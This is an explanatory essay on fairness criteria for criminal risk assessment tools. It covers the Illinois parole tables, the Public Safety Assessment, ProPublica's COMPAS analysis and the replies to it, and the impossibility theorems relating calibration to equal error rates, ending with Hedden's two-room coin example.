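# Algorithmic fairness criteria and individualized justice in criminal risk assessment

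## How risk scores are made and what it means to judge a person individually

A risk assessment tool is a questionnaire or statistical model that scores how likely a person is to be rearrested, to be reconvicted or to miss a court date. American officials use such tools at most stages of a criminal case. Stevenson and Cox (2026) report in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that more than 1,000 counties use them to help decide on bail and detention before trial, and that at least 27 states use them in sentencing. Officials also consult them when deciding on parole, how closely to supervise people on probation and where to place prisoners.

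Because a high risk score can lead to a person losing their liberty, people ask what would make the scores fair. One answer, from statistics, is to apply a group fairness measure, which is any test that requires some statistic of a tool's predictions to be equal across groups, such as races. An older answer, from law and moral philosophy, is that officials should judge a person on evidence about that person, regardless of what similar people have done.

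### The Illinois parole tables

Statistical prediction entered American criminal justice through parole, the supervised release of a prisoner before the sentence ends. In the 1920s Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes his procedure. Burgess classified the men on 21 items, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality, and worked out how often the men in each category had violated parole. A man received one point for every item on which his category had a lower violation rate than parolees overall. Burgess then grouped men with similar totals and counted the violators in each group.

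The first table covered 1,000 men. Of the 68 men with 16 or more points, 1.5 per cent had violated parole. The rate was 43.9 per cent among the 287 men with seven to nine points, and 76 per cent among the 25 men with the lowest scores, two to four points.

Illinois brought the method into its prisons in 1933. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) reports that the prisons at Joliet, Pontiac and Menard each had a table, and that the parole board received a statement of the violation rate in each candidate's group. Burgess thought this rate left the individual case undecided, because an inmate from a group with a 30 per cent violation rate could be one of the 30 in every 100 who violate or one of the 70 who do not. Board members had to use their own judgment, with a psychiatrist's report, a report on the man's job and home arrangements, and a hearing of the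 prisoner.

The tables were only modestly accurate. Schuessler cites a test of 22 published tables, which on average made 16 per cent fewer errors than predicting the more common outcome for everyone. They also became less accurate over time. Illinois built a new table in 1938 from earlier parolees, and men paroled in 1939 and 1940 violated parole at rates about 13 per cent lower, on average, than the table predicted. Parole outcomes had improved in every score band, and a table based on past frequencies could not account for that change.

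Burgess's items included race or nationality, and "social types" such as hobo and gangster. A later Illinois table counted being Black as an unfavourable mark. Stevenson and Cox trace these choices to eugenic criminology, the doctrine that crime comes mostly from innately inferior people, though they do not think this origin alone discredits the tools. Today's tools leave race out, but many of their inputs correlate strongly with it. Such an input can act as a proxy, a feature that stands in for another, as neighbourhood can for race.

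### How a present-day tool works

Makers of newer tools follow much the same steps with more data. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, is a convenient example because its factors and weights are public.

Developers build risk scores from past records. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that supports courts using the PSA, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built the tool in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions. Only about half were usable. In the rest, the data were incomplete or the defendant had been detained, so the records could not show whether that person would have missed a court date or stayed out of trouble if released. The tool is therefore based on the behaviour of people whom judges released, who may differ from those they detained.

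The makers next choose the targets, which are the outcomes to predict. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists three for the PSA: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. The makers then look for features in the records that correlate with those outcomes. The PSA uses nine, including age at the current arrest, a pending charge, previous convictions and previous failures to appear. They do not include race, ethnicity or geography, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) points out, or housing, employment or mental health.

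Each feature needs a weight. Burgess gave every item one point. The PSA's weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability *p* of a yes-or-no outcome from several features at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here each *x* is a feature (for example, 1 if the defendant has a pending charge and 0 if not), and a computer picks the *b* values that best fit the past cases. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives an odds ratio. If *b* is 0.7, the odds ratio is about 2, so the odds of the outcome are about twice as high for people with the feature as for otherwise similar people without it. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes one of the PSA's researchers as saying that the points follow these odds ratios, simplified to make scoring easier.

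The PSA adds up a defendant's points to get a raw score for each outcome. It converts the raw scores for failure to appear and new arrest to a scale from one to six. For violence, it reports only whether a flag is present or absent.

The last step is to tie scores to decisions. The simplest way is to set a threshold above which a person counts as high risk. Courts that use the PSA are supposed to draw up a local grid linking scores to conditions of release, so the same score can lead to different treatment in two counties. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have done no harm, compared with releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, and that judgment cannot be derived from the data.

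Some other tools combine static factors, such as age at first arrest, with dynamic factors that can change over time, such as current employment or drug use. Some use machine learning to search large databases for patterns that no one specified beforehand, but the patterns they find may occur only by chance in one dataset.

### Reading the errors off a table

Suppose that a court scores 1,000 people, releases them all, and later counts who reoffended. The numbers here are invented.

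| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Low risk | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffended: 200 of 1,000, or 20 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of people classed as high risk among those who did not reoffend: 100 of 800, or 12.5 per cent.
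- The false negative rate is the share of people classed as low risk among those who did reoffend: 50 of 200, or 25 per cent.
- The positive predictive value is the share of people who reoffended among those classed as high risk: 150 of 250, or 60 per cent.

The false positive rate is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides the false positives by the number of people predicted to reoffend, which here would give 100 out of 250, or 40 per cent. That figure is usually called the false discovery rate, and it equals 100 per cent minus the positive predictive value. On that definition, any two groups with the same positive predictive value would have the same false positive rate, and a well-known conflict between fairness tests would disappear only because the wrong denominator was used.

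Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the court uses the same tool on the same people but raises the threshold until only 140 count as high risk, 100 of whom reoffend, the false positive rate drops to 5 per cent (40 of 800) and the false negative rate rises to 50 per cent (100 of 200).

To compare groups, one draws up a separate table for each. Equalized odds holds when the false positive rate is the same in every group compared and the false negative rate is too. Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. It holds when a given score goes with the same frequency of reoffending in every group, and that frequency equals the score:

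$$\Pr(\text{reoffends} \mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{group}=g) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } g$$

If a calibrated tool gives 100 Black defendants and 100 white defendants a score of 0.3, about 30 in each group will reoffend. A score on a one-to-six scale has to be translated into a frequency before it can be compared with the actual reoffending rate. Calibration compares reoffending rates across groups among people with the same score, whereas equalized odds compares how the tool classified people in each group who had the same outcome. In 2016, ProPublica's journalists and the maker of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reached opposite conclusions about whether the tool was fair, largely because they used these two different kinds of test.

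### Rearrest and reoffending

The table's columns are labeled by whether people reoffended, but courts rarely know that. They know whom the police arrested again. The people who reoffend and the people who are rearrested only partly overlap, because some people commit crimes without being caught and the police arrest some people who have done nothing. A "false positive" in a real study may therefore be someone who reoffended but was not caught.

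If this gap were the same for everyone, it would mostly make the predictions less precise. But it also distorts comparisons between groups when police watch some more closely than others. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released people, 300 of whom commit a new offence. If police arrest a third of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and two thirds in the second, the recorded base rates will be 10 and 20 per cent, even though 30 per cent of each group reoffended.

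The same policing also affects the features a tool uses. Past arrests will have accumulated faster in the second neighbourhood, so a tool that counts them will give residents there higher scores. Checking those scores against later arrests will seem to confirm them, because the same patrols affect both. A tool can therefore be perfectly calibrated for rearrest and still overstate one group's offending relative to another's.

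How much this matters depends on what the tool predicts. Many tools predict rearrest for any offence, including drug and minor offences, as Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* notes. Some scholars would rather count only arrests for violent crime because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers think such arrests depend less on where police choose to look. Arrests for violent crime are also rarer, which leaves fewer cases to estimate from.

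A high risk score can help bring about a higher one later if it leads to detention. People held in jail before trial plead guilty at considerably higher rates than people who are released, and the conviction counts against them the next time a court scores them.

### The demand for individual judgment

Better data would address much of this, but not the objection to being judged by other people's records at all. A distinction the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew in 1974, between comparative and non-comparative justice, helps to clarify that objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy organises the fairness debate around a similar one. Both kinds of justice give people their due, but they determine it differently. In comparative justice, what a person is due depends on how others fare. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one receives twice the sentence,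 the complaint rests on comparing the two sentences. In non-comparative justice, a person's due is independent of anyone else's. A court that convicts an innocent man wrongs him, and it would wrong him just as much if it convicted every other innocent defendant too.

Equalized odds is purely comparative, because checking whether it holds requires comparing groups. Calibration is partly comparative. One can check within a single group whether the frequencies match the scores, but checking whether a score means the same for everyone requires at least two groups. American constitutional law roughly parallels Feinberg's division. Courts mostly handle complaints about unequal treatment under the equal protection clause, and complaints that a person was denied the treatment they were owed under the due process clause.

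The non-comparative complaint against risk tools is about how they reach a conclusion. The philosopher Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, sets out the reasoning, known as actuarial inference:

1. This person has feature G.
2. Among other people with G, a share *x* had outcome F.
3. So one should be about *x* confident that this person will have outcome F.

Every tool that scores individuals, from Burgess's tables to machine learning, forecasts what a person will do from what other people with the same features went on to do. This is true even when a feature reflects something the person did, such as an earlier conviction. Individualized evidence, by contrast, is connected to what this person did or intends. Examples are a threat against a witness or a plane ticket bought for the week of the trial.

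Adding features narrows the reference class, the group of people whose past records are used to estimate one person's risk, but the estimate still rests on evidence about other people. Everyone belongs to many such classes, and the tool's maker chooses which ones count. If a 22-year-old with a pending charge has a steady job, the PSA does not take the job into account, because employment is not one of its nine factors. A tool that included it would give a more tailored estimate, based on a smaller group of other people.

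Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, brought the complaint into national politics in 2014. In an interview reported in PBS NewsHour's *Holder* (2014), he objected to "using group data to make an individualized determination". He then gave a speech to defence lawyers, published as *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers* (2014), in which he worried that risk scores in sentencing might undermine "individualized and equal justice", particularly where they drew on education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood. Holder accepted risk tools in general and credited them with helping parole boards, but he argued that a sentence should rest on the crime, its circumstances and the defendant's own criminal history.

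Holder's phrase combines two demands, and it is possible to meet one without the other. A tool can have equal error rates for every racial group while still basing each score on how other people behaved. A judge who looked only at what each defendant had done and planned to do could still be wrong more often about one group than another.

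## COMPAS in Broward County: two tests of bias that cannot both be passed

In 2014 Holder also asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores were biased. The commission did not, so ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, did its own study. Its reporters examined COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a widely used tool that Northpointe, now Equivant, sells to courts and prisons. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large, its judges see COMPAS scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws.

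*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and he got a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Age probably accounts for much of the difference between their scores. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as defendants aged 25 to 45 with similar criminal histories. One pair of people cannot establish racial bias in any case, so the argument for it rests on the other defendants.

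### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept those of the 11,757 assessed before trial (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

The reporters then searched court and jail records up to 1 April 2016 for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 matches and found that 3.75 per cent were wrong. They counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. "Reoffended" below therefore refers to new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of new crimes.

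To count errors, the reporters set the threshold between 4 and 5, so medium and high scores both counted as higher risk. They based this on Northpointe's guide for practitioners, according to which medium and high scores get more attention from supervision agencies than low scores. The sample had 7,214 defendants, 3,696 of them Black and 2,454 white, for whom the reporters believed they had two years of follow-up.

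| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Nearly half of the Black defendants who were not arrested again had a higher-risk score, compared with fewer than a quarter of the white defendants who were not arrested again. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio.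 COMPAS's separate score for violent crime had a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants.

The article also called the violence score "remarkably unreliable", because only 20 per cent of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent offence. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because only about 11 per cent of all the defendants in that sample were later arrested for a violent offence, so the people with higher scores were arrested for one at nearly twice the average rate. When an outcome is rare, most of the people a tool flags will not have it unless the tool is extremely accurate.

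### The replies

Northpointe's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied that summer. They thought a test of bias should start from the score, because that is all a judge has. It helps a judge who sees an 8 to know how often people with such a score reoffend. The judge cannot use a statistic that depends on whether this defendant will reoffend, because that is not yet known. The reoffending rates for people with such scores were close for the two races, at 63 and 59 per cent. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores.

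ProPublica accepted that point but held that the scores look different from the defendants' side. COMPAS put 59 per cent of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, while 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 per cent. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a system like this could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

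In the same reply, ProPublica misdescribed its main result by writing that 45 per cent of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Those figures are the shares of defendants who did not reoffend but had been given higher-risk scores. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend, so white defendants fared slightly worse on the measure ProPublica's sentence describes. ProPublica and Northpointe disagree about which of these two groups should be the denominator.

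A more detailed attack came from three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which appeared in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016. They reanalysed 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files, using the approach that psychologists take to bias in educational tests. On that approach a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. They found these rates of new arrest:

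| COMPAS category | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

They also fitted a logistic regression that predicted new arrests from age, sex and COMPAS score, then added race. Race made no statistically significant difference, and neither did an interaction term between race and score, which would have detected a steeper relationship between score and risk for one race. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70 per cent of the time among Black defendants and 69 per cent among white defendants.

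COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, but they were roughly calibrated across the two races. Low-scoring Black defendants reoffended at a rate six percentage points higher than low-scoring white defendants, so by this test any bias in COMPAS slightly favoured Black defendants.

Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe designed these scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This is a fair criticism, but mostly of Broward County, which used the scales on people awaiting trial. They also criticized the reporters for inferring a racial difference from a result that missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance, even in a sample of over 10,000. That criticism is fair too, but it concerns a side analysis and not the error rates.

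They also objected that ProPublica had merged three risk categories into two, and argued for testing both possible thresholds. When they did, the false positive rates were 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants with the lower threshold, and 14 and 5 per cent with the higher one. They too found the gap that ProPublica reported, but did not think it was evidence of bias.

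### Why the error rates had to differ

Both sides had their numbers roughly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this was possible with an identity that relates the four statistics at the bottom of ProPublica's table. The identity takes a few steps to derive.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who reoffend is *pN*. The tool misses a share of them equal to the false negative rate (FNR) and correctly flags the rest:

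$$\text{true positives} = pN(1-\text{FNR})$$

Of the people it flags, a share equal to the positive predictive value (PPV) reoffend and the other 1 − PPV do not, so:

$$\text{false positives} = \text{true positives}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR), and *N* cancels:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

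This holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories, however it does the sorting. With Broward's figures it gives:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

Those are the published false positive rates. The first factor, *p*/(1 − *p*), is the group's odds of reoffending, which redesigning the tool cannot change.

Now suppose a tool had a predictive value of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent for both groups. The last two factors would multiply to 0.4 in each group. The false positive rate would then be 0.4 × 1.059, or about 42 per cent, for Black defendants and 0.4 × 0.649, or about 26 per cent, for white defendants. The difference comes entirely from the groups' different base rates.

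Requiring equal error rates instead would make the predictive values unequal. If COMPAS had its overall error rates (32 per cent false positives and 37 per cent false negatives) in both groups, 67 per cent of the Black defendants it flagged would reoffend, compared with 56 per cent of the white defendants it flagged. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag more seriously for a Black defendant than for a white one.

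The third possibility is to keep the predictive values and the false positive rates equal and let the false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate at the same predictive value would have required the tool to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 per cent.

The gap in error rates matters when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS rates as higher risk. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants then serve on average 2.6 months longer than white defendants (12 months times the difference in false positive rates). Among those who would have reoffended, Black defendants serve 2.4 months longer. Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Before adjustment, the odds that a Black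 non-reoffender had a higher-risk score were about 2.6 times those of a white non-reoffender. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still about 1.7 times as high. The same error rates would have quite different effects where a high score brings extra help and no extra punishment, as some probation services intend.

### Problems with the Broward data

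ProPublica's data, which researchers have used in a great many papers on fairness, contain a serious mistake that no one pointed out for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting defendants' scoring dates. ProPublica's records stop on 1 April 2016, so a two-year follow-up is possible only for people the county scored by 1 April 2014. The reporters dropped people scored later if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data. Without them, the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants falls from 45.1 per cent to 36.2 per cent.

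The mistake barely affects ProPublica's headline finding. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the reporters selected those people correctly, so it does not change. The false negative rate hardly changes, because it is calculated only among reoffenders and the extra ones were much like the rest.

Predictive values do change. The predictive value for all defendants falls from 61 to roughly 52 per cent when Chouldechova's identity is applied with the same error rates and a base rate of 36.2 per cent. A higher-risk label from COMPAS was thus right only about half the time. This weakens Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's, because Northpointe's defence relied on predictive value. The two tests still conflict, since the identity shows that a difference in base rates is enough to cause the conflict. If the mistake inflated both races' reoffending counts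 in the same proportion, the corrected base rates would be about 42 and 31 per cent.

Other reanalyses have looked for bias without comparing error rates. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) applied causal methods, which try to separate the effect of race from the effects of factors correlated with it. They report that race causes higher scores, and that common statistical models add to the bias already in the data. The first finding, if it holds up, is more damaging to COMPAS than ProPublica's, because different base rates would not explain it. The second is better evidence about models that people fit to the Broward records than about how COMPAS produced its scores. They treat those records as COMPAS's training data, but the records begin in 2013, and Northpointe had published a validation study of the tool by 2009.

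Most of the argument has been about Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) uses the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, and reports evidence of disparate impact on them too.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity applies once someone has sorted people into two categories. One might hope to escape it by giving judges the scores themselves and never setting a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work either. They considered scores that are probabilities, and three conditions that one might want them to meet:

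- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share *v* of the people with score *v* reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores without a threshold.

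The theorem is that no way of assigning scores can meet all three conditions except in two cases. One is perfect prediction, where the available information determines with certainty who will reoffend, so the tool can give every future reoffender a 1 and everyone else a 0. The other is equal base rates. If 40 per cent of each group reoffend, a tool that gives everybody 0.4 meets all three conditions, though it would be useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. More informative scores may also meet the conditions in that case.

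The proof begins with calibration. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, 30 of them reoffend, and their scores also add up to 30. The same is true of every other score, so the scores of a whole group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. The average score in the group is therefore its base rate, *p*.

Now write *x* for the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* for the average score of people who do. The group's average is a mixture of the two:

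$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With Broward's base rates that means

$$x = 1.059\,(1-y) \quad\text{and}\quad x = 0.649\,(1-y)$$

Both equations can hold only if 1 − *y* is zero. Then *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and many pairs of *x* and *y* satisfy them.

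If an imperfect but calibrated tool gives reoffenders in both groups an average score of 0.6, it must give Black non-reoffenders an average of 0.42 and white non-reoffenders an average of 0.26. Calibration requires a higher average score for the group with the higher reoffending rate. Because the tool can't tell exactly who will reoffend, some of the increase goes to people who never do.

The proof applies whether a computer or a person produces the scores, so a judge who privately estimated each defendant's risk would face the same limits. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), a criminology paper, reaches the same conclusion and identifies different base rates as a major complication in practice.

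### How much room is left

These results mean that a tool cannot pass every test, but they do not make a gap as large as the one in Broward inevitable, because the size of the required gap depends on how accurate the tool is. At a predictive value of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent, the false positive rates were 42 and 26 per cent, a gap of 16 points. On the same base rates, a tool with a predictive value of 80 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent would have false positive rates of 21 and 13 per cent, a gap of 8 points. Nobody has a tool that accurate for predicting rearrest, though the theorem does not rule one out.

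Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a tool comes close to meeting all three conditions, the base rates must be close to equal or the predictions close to perfect. As the violations shrink to zero, the permitted distance from one of those two cases also shrinks to zero. A court can't use this result to determine whether a given compromise is available, because a violation of a few points may be enough to allow quite different base rates.

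Chouldechova found that in Broward, accepting a small difference in predictive value between the two groups would allow their error rates to be nearly equal. If the predictive value were 69 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, then by her identity both groups could have a false negative rate of 48 per cent, with false positive rates of about 25 and 23 per cent respectively. That would nearly close the gap that ProPublica objected to, but it would miss many more Black reoffenders than COMPAS did. The identity shows only that these numbers are consistent with each other. Achieving them with COMPAS scores would require something like a higher threshold for Black defendants, which raises its own legal questions.

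Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, made the trade-off exact. They start from a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group. They then measure two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration is how much more often members of one group reoffend than members of the other with the same score. Imbalance is how much higher one group's scores are among people with the same outcome. Each is an average that gives more weight to scores or outcomes where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The two always add up to a fixed total:

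$$\text{imbalance}+\text{miscalibration}=\text{MSE}\times\big[\Pr(\text{Black}\mid\text{reoffends})-\Pr(\text{Black}\mid\text{does not})\big]$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 if they reoffended and 0 if they didn't. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If miscalibration and both kinds of imbalance are zero, the budget must be zero too, which requires either perfect prediction or equal base rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is therefore a special case.

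The budget for Broward can be calculated from ProPublica's table. If everyone in the higher-risk category is given a score of 0.62 and everyone in the low category 0.32, the shares of each that reoffended, the mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants make up 66.3 per cent of the people who reoffended and 54.7 per cent of those who did not, a difference of 0.116. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a budget of 0.0263. Miscalibration accounts for 0.0116 of this (44 per cent) and imbalance for 0.0147 (56 per cent).

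At this threshold, COMPAS's unfairness was split fairly evenly between the two tests. If Northpointe had made the risk categories mean exactly the same thing for both races without making the tool more accurate, the unfairness would have shifted entirely to the error rates, and the differences that ProPublica complained about would have grown overall.

The identity implies that a less accurate tool has more total unfairness to spread across the tests. Making a tool fairer by any single test can still reduce its accuracy, since forcing it to pass usually means throwing away information. Elzayn and Goldin found in experiments that many methods for making tools fairer mostly swap one kind of unfairness for another. They also cite Bell and colleagues, who found that more accurate models make it easier to satisfy several tests approximately. One weakness of the identity is that its terms can be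 positive or negative, so unfairness to one group at one score can cancel unfairness to the other group elsewhere, and a small total can hide both.

Another way out is to give judges calibrated scores and require equal error rates only of the high-or-low decisions based on them. This is sometimes possible because the people above a threshold may have a different mixture of scores in each group, so a high classification need not have the same predictive value in both, even when the scores are calibrated. Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when such scores exist. Their result doesn't contradict Chouldechova's, because the predictive values of the decisions still differ when the base rates do.

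### Where the base rates come from

All these results take the base rates as given, and in Broward those are rates of arrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that there is no good evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. If the two groups actually reoffended equally often, a tool could in principle pass both tests for reoffending while failing one of them for rearrest. Making such a tool fairer might not make it less accurate at predicting crime, even if it looked less accurate when checked against arrests.

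That argument is sound within its limits, but it is hard to apply because nobody can compute error rates for crimes that the police never solved, which are most crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015 in which police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. We can't tell from the Broward data whether unequal policing accounts for all of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent, accounts for some of it, or hides a difference in the other direction.

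Base rates may also respond to the tool. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study a model in which people choose how to behave based partly on how an institution will classify them and the consequences of that classification. In their model, an institution can meet both kinds of test in two stages. First it adjusts the classifications, partly at random, until the error rates are the same in both groups. Then it adjusts the penalties or rewards attached to each classification until both groups offend at the same rate. When base rates and error rates are equal across groups, predictive values are too.

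The drawback is that the same classification can have different consequences depending on a person's group. In a criminal court, members of one race could receive a heavier penalty than members of another with the same label, and a court seems very unlikely to accept this. Penn and Patty do not recommend it, and they show that equal stakes are sometimes compatible with the other conditions. Their model also seems to fit tax compliance, where people know the rules and can plan around them, better than it fits a defendant who first encounters COMPAS after an arrest. Still, the model is a useful reminder that a policy might equalize base rates.

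Even then, passing the usual tests would not prove that a tool is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of such tests can do this. Many fairness tests compare the two groups' averages for some function of people's features, such as whether the tool flags them. The whole difference between the groups' data is like an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test measures the arrow's length in one direction, and the tool passes if that length is zero. A finite number of tests covers only a finite number of directions, so if the arrow is not zero and the tool passes every test, the arrow must point in a direction that none of them measures. The tool would fail a further test in that direction. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even if the base rates are equal.

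Matsui Smola and Smola also strengthen the older results. If base rates differ between two groups, an informative but imperfect score can meet at most one of three standards: equal distributions of scores across the groups, equal distributions among people with the same outcome, and equal reoffending rates among people with the same score. They note that researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s.

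The checklist theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because it guarantees only that some further test will fail, not that anyone would have a reason to care about that test. If Black defendants in a county are on average two years younger than white defendants, a "test" that compares average ages fails, but few people would call the tool unfair on that ground alone. Deciding which differences matter requires a view about what fairness is for, which can't be derived from mathematics. Kleinberg and colleagues were careful not to recommend which of their three conditions a court should give up.

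## Hedden's coin-flip example and the dispute over which fairness test is right

If no realistic tool can pass every fairness test, then either every realistic tool is unfair or some of the tests do not measure fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that nearly all of the tests do not measure fairness. He describes a predictor that nobody could reasonably call unfair and checks which tests it fails. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a test, then fairness does not require passing that test.

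Hedden uses "unfairness" to mean treating individuals differently because of their group. A tool that misjudges someone for a reason unrelated to race may still wrong that person, but not in the way ProPublica alleged.

### The two rooms

In Hedden's example, each person gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads, where landing heads stands in for reoffending. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

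Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. To exclude chance variation, suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A, heads | Room A, tails | Room B, heads | Room B, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Predicted tails | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

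Ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Hedden collects eleven tests from the literature. The predictor passes calibration and fails the other ten:

| Quantity that should be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
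| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Calibration holds however the coins are divided between the rooms, because each score equals the coin's true chance of landing heads. In this example it is easy to meet, since no score occurs in both rooms and there is nothing to compare across them.

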